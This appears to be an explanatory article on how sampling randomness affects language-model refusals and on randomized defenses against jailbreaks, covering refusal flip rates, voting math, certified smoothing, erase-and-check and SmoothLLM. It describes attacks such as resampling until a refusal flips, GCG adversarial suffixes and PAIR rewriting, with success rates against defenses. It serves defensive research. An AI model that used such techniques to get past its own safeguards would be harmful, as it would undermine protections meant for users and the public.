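# Sampling variability as a defense for language models: randomized refusals, smoothing, consistency checks and ensemble voting

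## How sampling enters an attack and a defense

A large language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse one the first time and help with it the next. Attackers can exploit this by repeating the request. Some researchers think defenders can also benefit by adding randomness of their own. Whether they do depends on where the randomness enters and how the defender uses it.

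### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

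where $T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The decoder, the software that selects tokens, draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the decoder chooses to look up the order 64% of the time and to deny the request 2% of the time. These figures are 87% and 0.1% at temperature 0.5, and 45% and 8% at temperature 2. Temperature doesn't change the scores, only how often the decoder chooses a token other than the highest-scoring one. Since each token becomes part of the context for the next, one unlikely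 choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, model, prompt and numerical conditions, the decoder produces the same text. Researchers who want a new draw change the seed.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the top-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, but the outputs of hosted models still vary. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes in its developer documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

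A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add a list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation that users see to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with traffic, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes. When the two top-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last digits can change which one the model picks. The team asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave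 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

The effect is inconsistent. In a test from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt ran in five batch settings, and only the batch of eight produced different text, starting at token 58. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the effect to the same numerical cause and describes it as large enough to invalidate a benchmark that ignores it. Temperature zero therefore reduces variation in a hosted model but can't be relied on to eliminate it.

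### Attacks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that diverts a model from its user's task. The attacker hides these instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and may never prompt the model directly.

Any claim that a defense works depends on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change, and what they can try and how many times. A defense that stops a single prompt from someone unfamiliar with it may fail against someone who can send a thousand prompts, or who has studied the defense and designed an attack to get past it, known as an adaptive attack.

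Attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Many papers count a target as broken if any of several attempts works, and ASR@N is the share of targets broken within N attempts. ASR@N depends on the per-attempt success rate, $p$, which is the probability that one attempt on one target succeeds, taken over the randomness of the model and the defense. ASR@N can be much higher than $p$. If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 independent attempts is about 60%.

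An attack's measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the responses. When there are thousands of them, the judge is usually a program, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as harmful, but only 2.7% of the time when a Qwen3 model scored the same attack against a written rubric. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. In 31 of 50 responses that the team reviewed from one model, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

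A judge that is a language model also samples its verdicts. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges assess the same jailbreaks repeatedly. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero. Varying the temperature of the attacked model changed ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so these figures are rough, but they are reason enough to check how much of any reported instability comes from the judge.

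### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and since revised, is the most detailed measurement of unstable refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The prompts were plain requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak applied. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its responses did not all get the same label.

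| Share of prompts that flipped across five seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Temperature 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Between 5 and 12% of prompts flipped at temperature 0, and roughly 12 to 24% flipped at temperature 1. Across all 20 responses, 18 to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model.

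Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five greedy responses were byte-identical, so any disagreement had to come from the labeling. Llama 3.1 had 643 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to one of them. Qwen 2.5 had 154, with mixed labels on nine. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips are therefore judge noise, and there may be more, because the check cannot detect noise on prompts whose responses differed. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same rate on all 876 prompts, it alone would produce about 51 flips, but the rate may differ on the other prompts. Larsen could not run the check on Qwen 3 or Gemma. The temperature 0 figures probably overstate how unstable the models are, at least for Qwen 2.5.

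Not every flip involves dangerous help. Many were between refusal and partial help, and when Larsen merged those two labels, the overall flip rate, averaged over the models, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category. 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts failed to get the same label on at least 16 of 20 responses, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. Models seem to be inconsistent mostly where the line between harmful and acceptable is unclear. Within each model, prompts that drew more compliance tended to be less stable. Yet compliance was lowest when the temperature was raised to 1, which Larsen suspects reflects incoherent answers rather than better safety.

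All four models are small, and it is an open question whether today's frontier models flip this often. But the basic finding recurs in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which reports failure rates above zero for every model tested, even with fixed prompts and conservative settings.

### Drawing once, or voting

Larsen recommends lowering the temperature and, for high-stakes decisions, taking a vote among several responses. Other defenders would deliberately add randomness, which can go in three places.

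One place sampling enters is decoding, where the defender can change the temperature or draw again with a new seed. This option is mainly available to whoever runs the model. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models lists temperature as unsupported, and according to LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to many providers' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request that changes the temperature from its default. Extra randomness at this stage can also do harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a defense meant to preserve refusals at high temperatures.

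The defender can also randomize the input by changing characters, dropping words or paraphrasing the prompt before it reaches the model. Or the system can choose at random among several models or prompt templates (the fixed text it puts around a user's message).

These options differ in how they affect $p$. Running the same prompt with a new seed samples again from the same distribution, so $p$ doesn't change. Changing the prompt or the model produces a different distribution, which can change $p$. An attack that depends on an exact string of characters may stop working once a few of them change, while a model can usually still answer an ordinary question that contains a typo. Changing the prompt or the model may also make a refusal less likely.

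A defender who adds randomness can use it in two ways. A draw-once defense makes one random choice per request and acts on it. A voting defense runs several random or separate copies and acts on their combined result.

Suppose a harmful request succeeds on 30% of draws. A draw-once system fails 30% of the time. Now let the system take 11 independent draws and comply only if at least six of them comply. The chance that it fails is

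$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

which for $p = 0.3$ comes to about 8%. If the request succeeds on 60% of draws, the same vote fails about 75% of the time, and the defender would have done better to draw once.

| Success rate per draw | Draw once fails | Majority of 11 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
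| 80% | 80% | 99% |

Majority voting amplifies whichever response is already more common, and more draws strengthen the effect. With 51 draws, a harmful request that succeeds on 30% of single draws almost never gets a majority, while one that succeeds on 60% gets a majority more than 90% of the time. Voting can also reduce wrongful refusals. If a model refuses a harmless question on 30% of draws, a majority vote over 11 draws cuts the error rate to 8%.

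A defender who cares more about preventing harm than about convenience can require more than a majority. If the system complies only when all 11 draws comply, a request that succeeds on 60% of draws gets through about 0.4% of the time. This rule also affects ordinary users. If a model wrongly refuses an innocent question on 5% of draws, the system would refuse it 43% of the time.

In this calculation, $p$ must also be the rate for one particular request. An ASR of 30% over a whole benchmark might mean that every request succeeds on 30% of draws, in which case voting helps a great deal, or that 30% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case voting among redraws changes nothing. Real models fall somewhere between. In Larsen's data, 454 prompt-model pairs produced full compliance at least once, and the median expected number of tries to get it was two. That corresponds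 to compliance on about half of draws, the point at which voting stops helping. A majority vote among simple redraws would protect some of these cases and make others worse, which is why much of the interest in randomized defenses is in methods that change $p$ before they vote.

Independence is the other assumption. If all the copies share a weakness, they fail together, and 11 votes are worth little more than one.

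Researchers make four arguments for randomness as a defense. First, averaging verdicts over many altered copies of a prompt can support a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated set changes the result. Second, inconsistent answers can expose manipulation, a possibility that *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) draws from earlier work on variation across outputs. Third, a vote across separate documents or models can override the few that an attacker has corrupted. Fourth, unpredictable prompts, models or refusals leave the attacker without a fixed target to optimize against. Skeptics reply that an attacker who can retry, or who plans for the randomness, still gets through eventually, and that the published guarantees cover only a narrow range of attacks.

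## The case for guarantees: averaging a classifier over altered copies of a text

Researchers usually test a defense by running known attacks against it, but later attacks often get through. One early defense against jailbreaks looked for gibberish, because the first automated attacks appended nonsense tokens to a harmful request. Newer attacks such as AutoDAN evaded these filters by generating natural-looking strings, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) recount in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. In computer vision, too, new attacks had already defeated earlier defenses.

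Supporters of certified defenses hope to end the cycle with proofs. A certificate covers every attack within a stated set, such as all texts that differ from the original in at most three words. It holds however the attacker found the text, even if the method was unknown when the defender computed the proof. Testing can't provide the same guarantee because the sets are too large to try every text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports certificates for a spam filter that typically cover more than 10<sup>72</sup> variants of a single message. Real attacks may still fall outside such sets, where the certificates don't apply.

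The proofs apply to classifiers, programs that return one of a fixed set of labels, such as a filter that marks prompts as harmful or safe. (SmoothLLM and related defenses try to extend the idea to chat models.)

### The original result, for images

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is very hard, so defenders who use randomized smoothing prove something about a vote among its outputs instead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label.

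Suppose the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$. Then no alteration of the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result. The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. With only two labels the formula reduces to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier gives 90% of the copies the same label, the radius $R$ is about 0.64. At 99% it is about 1.16.

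The proof works because the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with the noisy copies of a slightly altered image. The defender knows only that the classifier returns label A on a share $p_A$ of the first group. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all the classifiers consistent with that fact, the one that does worst on the second group has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the alteration. Even this classifier returns label A on the second group with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the alteration. That probability stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any classifier with the same $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

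On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their system gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel across its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. The version that did best at radius 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with only 44% for the version that did best at radius 3.

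### Hiding words instead of adding noise

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a word such as "not" can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mathematics changes too. The Gaussian proof ranks all possible noisy copies by how much likelier the attack makes them, then cuts the ranking at the exact point the bound requires. With altered texts, groups of copies are tied in this ranking, and the required point may fall inside a tie, where there is no place to cut. The tightest bound then comes from solving an optimization problem rather than from a simple formula.

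Defenses for text therefore randomize in other ways, by replacing words with synonyms, hiding them behind a placeholder (masking), or deleting them. Masking has the simplest proof. It is based on an image method from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), which hid random pixels instead of adding noise to all of them. The median certificate covered changes to any 8 pixels in images of handwritten digits and any 16 in ImageNet photographs.

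Suppose a message has $n$ words and an attacker has replaced up to $r$ of them. The defender picks $k$ words at random to keep, masks the rest and runs the classifier on the result, then repeats this with new random choices. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof, which requires little more than counting.

Compare the original message with the attacked one, keeping the same $k$ positions in both. If the mask covers every edited word, the two copies are identical and the classifier treats them identically. The attack can matter only in copies where at least one edited word is still visible. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose which words to keep, and $\binom{n-r}{k}$ of them avoid all $r$ edited words. The share of copies that contain an edited word is therefore

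$$D = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Even if the attacker gets the label they want on every one of those copies, the share of copies with the correct label falls by at most $D$. If that share was above $\tfrac{1}{2} + D$ before the attack, it stays above one half, so the majority label is still correct.

The same reasoning also applies from the received message back to the original, which matters because the defender sees only the received message. If more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + D$ of the copies of that message get the same label, then any original within $r$ word replacements of it would have received that label too.

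Take a message of 20 words and an attacker who replaces three.

| Words kept, out of 20 | Share of copies with an edited word (D) | Share of copies that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | more than 65% |
| 2 | 0.28 | more than 78% |
| 3 | 0.40 | more than 90% |
| 4 | 0.51 | no certificate possible |
| 10 | 0.89 | no certificate possible |

Once $D$ reaches one half, the defender can't certify a result even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. To certify a 20-word message against three replacements, the classifier has to recognize it from three words or fewer. For a single replacement, $D$ equals $k/n$, the fraction of words each copy keeps, so the defender must still hide more than half of the text.

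The defender must keep a similarly small fraction of the words in a longer message. If the defender keeps 20 words out of 200, a certificate can cover at most six replacements. But 20 words reveal much more about a message than two do, so the method is more practical for long texts, especially when the evidence for the label is spread throughout. It works poorly when a single short phrase makes a request harmful, because most copies will not contain that phrase.

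### Estimating the vote

A 20-word message with two words kept has only 190 possible copies, and a defender could run them all. A 200-word message with 20 words kept has more than 10<sup>27</sup>, so the defender has to estimate the share from a random sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance.

The usual remedy is a Clopper-Pearson bound, a cautious lower estimate of the true share. If $m$ of $N$ sampled copies get the label, the bound is the smallest true share that would still produce $m$ or more matches with probability $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of error that the defender accepts. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the formula as

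$$\underline{p} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, m,\, N-m+1)$$

the $\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution. The defender certifies the message only if this lower estimate, rather than the raw share, clears the threshold.

In the 20-word example with two words kept, the threshold is 78.4%. If 85% of sampled copies get the same label and the defender accepts a 5% chance of error, 100 copies give a lower bound of about 77.8%, just below the threshold. With 1,000 copies the lower bound is about 83%, so the certificate holds.

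Large certificates require many more samples. Even if all $N$ copies agree, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/N}$, which approaches 1 slowly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, with a 0.1% chance of error, and certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing the vote toward a tie.

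Lin and colleagues say the method usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 model calls per input. They also note that the certificates shrink sharply unless the developer trained the classifier on noisy inputs. The theorem holds for any classifier, but one trained without noise tends to label the altered copies inconsistently, and a split vote certifies very little. This rules out many models that the defender can't retrain.

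Accepting a weaker guarantee can reduce the number of model calls. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a quick check calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, at a small radius, standard smoothing certified 70% of images using 1,950 model calls each. The quick check approved 56% with a single call, on top of the 50 calls used to choose the label. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. This guarantee assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble the calibration sample, so it is a poor fit for jailbreaks, where the attacker also chooses the request.

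### What the text methods can certify

Later methods followed the approach of two early ones, SAFER and RanMASK. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, randomly swaps words for synonyms from predefined lists, and its certificate covers attackers who substitute words from those lists. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, randomly masks words, and its certificate covers attackers who replace a limited number of words with any others.

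Neither covers an attacker who inserts or deletes words. Inserting one word at the start of a message shifts every later word by one position, so the masked copies no longer match. AdaptDel handles this by deleting words instead of masking them. Its certificates use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Two messages a few edits apart share most of their words in the same order, so heavy random deletion can reduce both to the same short text. The proof relies on this overlap in the same way that the masking proof relies on identical masked copies.

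An earlier method from the same group, CERT-ED, deleted a fixed share of the words. AdaptDel also deletes a fixed share from texts of average length or shorter, but it deletes a larger share from longer texts so that those all keep roughly the same number of words. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang and colleagues tested all three methods on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp (one of five ratings), film reviews from IMDB (positive or negative), emails from SpamAssassin (spam or not), and reliable and unreliable news articles from LUN. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained on texts with words deleted. They used 1,000 copies to choose each label and 4,000 to certify it, with a 5% chance of error.

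Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the average number of edits certified. A wrong answer counts as zero edits.

| Method | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.3% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 57.2%, 0.61 | 86.9%, 2.33 | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.9%, 4.83 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | 58.6%, 0.75 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 98.2%, 4.94 |
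| AdaptDel | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.9%, 5.65 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.2%, 0.77 | 88.1%, 2.77 | 96.9%, 12.35 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

RanMASK's numbers cover only substitutions, so its guarantee is weaker than the others. Its averages on spam and news are close to six, the maximum the masking bound allows when 90% of a 200-word text is hidden. AdaptDel+ gets well past six only by deleting more of the text.

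How much accuracy is lost by deleting more words depends on the task, because a few words are usually enough to recognize spam but not to tell a three-star review from a four-star one. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, the average certificate for spam grew from 0.53 edits to 11.58, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.7%. The higher rate left the classifier about 11 words of a typical email. For film reviews, the certificate grew from 0.34 edits to 4.26 and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%. For Yelp ratings, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 48.4% and the certificate still averaged only 1.41 edits.

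A certificate can cover a huge number of variants while allowing only a small number of edits, because each edit can introduce any word in a large vocabulary and so multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million or more. The certificate that covers 10<sup>72</sup> variants of an email allows about a dozen edits, in messages that average 228 words.

Using RoBERTa on a data-center graphics processor, AdaptDel took 2 to 4 seconds to certify each text, while RanMASK took 9 to 15 seconds. Thousands of calls to a large commercial model would take much longer and cost far more.

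Wang and colleagues designed CluCERT for models that a defender can use only through a provider's interface and can't retrain. A model first ranks the words of the input by importance and discards the least important. The system then makes 1,000 altered copies, replacing random words with synonyms from a dictionary so that each copy still reads as a sentence. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a majority vote.

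The team tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The average certificate covered 1.58 word substitutions on SST-2 (short film-review sentences), 3.51 on AG News (news stories to be classified by topic) and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). RanMASK's averages were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80, respectively.

These gains are less well supported than the masking bound. An attack can only flip copies that show an edited word and were classified correctly before the edit, so a defender who knew how many copies met both conditions could use a smaller penalty than $D$. Wang and colleagues estimate that number by assuming that copies containing the edited words are classified correctly about as often as any others. But an attacker would choose the words that matter most to the verdict, and copies containing those words are likely to be classified correctly more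 often than average. The estimate would then be too low, and the certificate would overstate how many substitutions the classifier can withstand. The proof also requires the replacement words to depend only on the visible words, whereas a synonym appears to depend on the hidden word. Finally, the certified number of substitutions applies to the shortened text, after a model has removed some words. An edit that changes which words are removed could have effects the certificate does not count.

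### Checking every deletion

All these methods need a majority because they protect every label equally. A safety filter can favor the unsafe label, because attackers disguise harmful prompts as safe ones and have little reason to do the opposite. Delattre and colleagues, who certify filters for combined text and images, label an input unsafe when the share of unsafe verdicts exceeds a threshold well below one half. Lowering the threshold also loosens the masking bound. If 10% of copies were enough to block a prompt, a defender who keeps 10 words out of 20 could again certify against three replacements, provided the filter flags at least 99.5% of copies before the attack. However, a lower threshold makes the filter block more harmless prompts.

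Erase-and-check, a method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, is the extreme case, in which one flagged copy is enough to block a prompt. It makes the copies by a fixed rule instead of at random. To guard against text appended to a prompt, the system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of $d$, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the attacker appended $d$ tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original harmful prompt, so a filter that flags the original will catch the attack whatever the added tokens are.

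The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts, so measuring it requires no attacks. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 prompts in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the job, it was 100% on 120 AdvBench prompts held back from training.

Kumar and colleagues also analyzed a majority vote over the same shortened versions, whereas erase-and-check needs the filter to be right about only one. The vote can never certify an appended string longer than half of $d$, because the filter might misclassify every version that still contains part of the string. The vote also fails if the filter stops recognizing the request once a few of the request's own words are gone.

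The drawback is that wrongly flagging a single version is enough to block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, running it on 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts. The measured rates were much lower, at 3% for the Llama 2 filter and 2% for the DistilBERT filter with up to 20 tokens removed from the end. The design helped, because the instructions told Llama 2 to treat short or incomplete requests as not harmful, and DistilBERT's training data included shortened safe prompts. The harmless test prompts were also easy ones, which ChatGPT had written on subjects like supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. A harder case would be "How do I kill a Python process?", which becomes "How do I kill a" when its last two words are removed.

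The computation required depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For text appended at the end, the number of checks grows linearly with $d$. For a block inserted anywhere, the system has to try removing every possible block, and DistilBERT took about 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover insertions of up to 30 tokens. For tokens scattered throughout the prompt, the system has to try removing every combination. On safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds to cover two scattered tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. A 200-token prompt has more than 80 billion combinations of six tokens.

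Checking only a random selection of the shortened versions takes less computation but loses the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues tested this variant, called RandEC, on harmful prompts with 20-token endings that an optimizer had found. With these endings, the DistilBERT filter alone missed every prompt. Checking 30% of the shortened versions raised detection above 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. The exact original would be among the checked versions only about 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from versions close to it, with a few of the added tokens left or a few of the original ones missing. No proof ensures that the filter will flag such versions, and the optimizer had targeted the filter alone rather than RandEC.

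## Averaging over altered prompts in chat models

The certificates for classifiers depend on counting labels, but a chat model writes free text, and ten differently worded answers have no majority. To apply smoothing to chat models, defenders therefore need a judge that first labels each response yes or no.

This is the same kind of program that researchers use to score attacks, but here it's part of the defense. The vote decides only whether the system should answer or refuse. The user receives a single response that the model wrote to a single prompt, not a combination of several.

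The judge's criterion also affects ordinary users. Suppose a model wrongly refuses an innocent request on three copies out of ten. If the judge checks for refusals, the other seven responses win the vote and the system returns one of them. If the judge checks for harmful content, all ten responses get the same verdict, and a system that picks one at random will return a refusal 30% of the time.

### SmoothLLM

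*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was the first such system. It was a response to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack from earlier that year that appends a nonsense suffix to a harmful request. GCG builds the suffix by automated search, keeping changes that make the model more likely to comply. Robey and colleagues found that altering a small percentage of the characters in a finished suffix often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten.

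SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of each incoming prompt and alters $q$% of the characters in each copy. It chooses the characters at random from the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is an adversarial suffix or where it begins. The "insert" version adds a random character after each chosen one, "swap" replaces each chosen character with a random one, and "patch" replaces a single unbroken run of characters. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix, so swapping 10% replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix.

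The model then responds to every copy, and the judge decides whether each response is a jailbreak. If more than half are, the vote is "jailbreak". Otherwise, it is "safe". The system returns a random response from those that agree with the vote.

The original tests used Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. With two copies and 10% of characters altered, the swap version cut GCG's ASR from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. The insert version did about as well, at 19.1% and 2.8%, and the patch version did worse, at 39.8% and 11.0%. With more than six copies, swapping brought the ASR below 1% on both models.

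Two copies are enough for a large effect partly because an attack must succeed on more than half of the copies to win the majority vote. With $N=2$, a tie isn't enough, so the attack has to succeed on both.

The judge in the GCG tests counted any response as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. When Robey and colleagues altered more of the prompt, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which such a judge can count as a jailbreak. Some of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) may therefore come from harmless responses.

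The perplexity filter, which rejects text as gibberish if a language model assigns it a very low probability, stops GCG as well as SmoothLLM does and takes much less compute. In a comparison on four models, both defenses brought GCG's ASR to 1% or lower, but the filter has to process the prompt only once and needs no extra responses.

The more important test is therefore an attack that reads like normal writing, such as PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the target model complies. SmoothLLM with ten copies and 5% of characters altered cut PAIR's ASR from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. It did better on GPT-3.5, where the ASR fell from 76% to 12%, although the perplexity filter alone cut it to 15%.

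### The cost to ordinary users

SmoothLLM needs $N$ responses for every request. Robey and colleagues argue that this takes far less computation than the attack, since GCG queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix, while the defense typically uses 20 queries or fewer. However, an attacker can reuse a working suffix, while the defender has to run the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones.

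Running the copies in parallel keeps the delay small. On Vicuna, the swap version took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. But the model still has to generate just as much text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that SmoothLLM raised latency and energy use on Llama 3.1 8B by more than 400%.

Garbling the prompt also makes the model's answers worse. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% and Vicuna 77.4% without a defense. With 5% of characters altered, the best scores were 70.3% and 71.9%, from the patch version with 20 copies. Swapping gave 64.3% and 66.1% with 20 copies, but only 55.1% and 58.8% with two, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The two-copy setting that worked so well against GCG alters 10% of characters rather than 5%.

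How much accuracy a model loses with SmoothLLM depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 55% to 44% for Mistral 7B and from 80% to 72% for Qwen2 7B. None of the three models lost accuracy on multiple-choice law questions. A likely reason is that changing one digit produces a different mathematics problem, whereas a long legal question is still readable with typos in it.

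SmoothLLM also made models refuse harmless requests more often. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, outright refusals rose from 6.4% to 15.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 8.0% to 14.9% for Qwen2 7B, but only from 4.8% to 5.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

One possible remedy is to use the altered copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a variant of this, and the model followed instructions as well as it did with no defense. Their published rule is puzzling, though, because under it the system answers the original prompt whenever the vote is "safe". When the alterations break an attack's suffix, the model refuses the copies, the vote is "safe", and the system would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact. Yet they report attack success rates about as low as before, which suggests that the description is incomplete.

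### Rewriting the prompt

Several of the same researchers then replaced random typos with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which uses seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating the prompt, summarizing it, paraphrasing it, and converting it to a formatted document. The model itself does the rewriting, and because it samples its words, the same instruction produces different copies. The rest works as in SmoothLLM, with ten copies, a judge and a vote.

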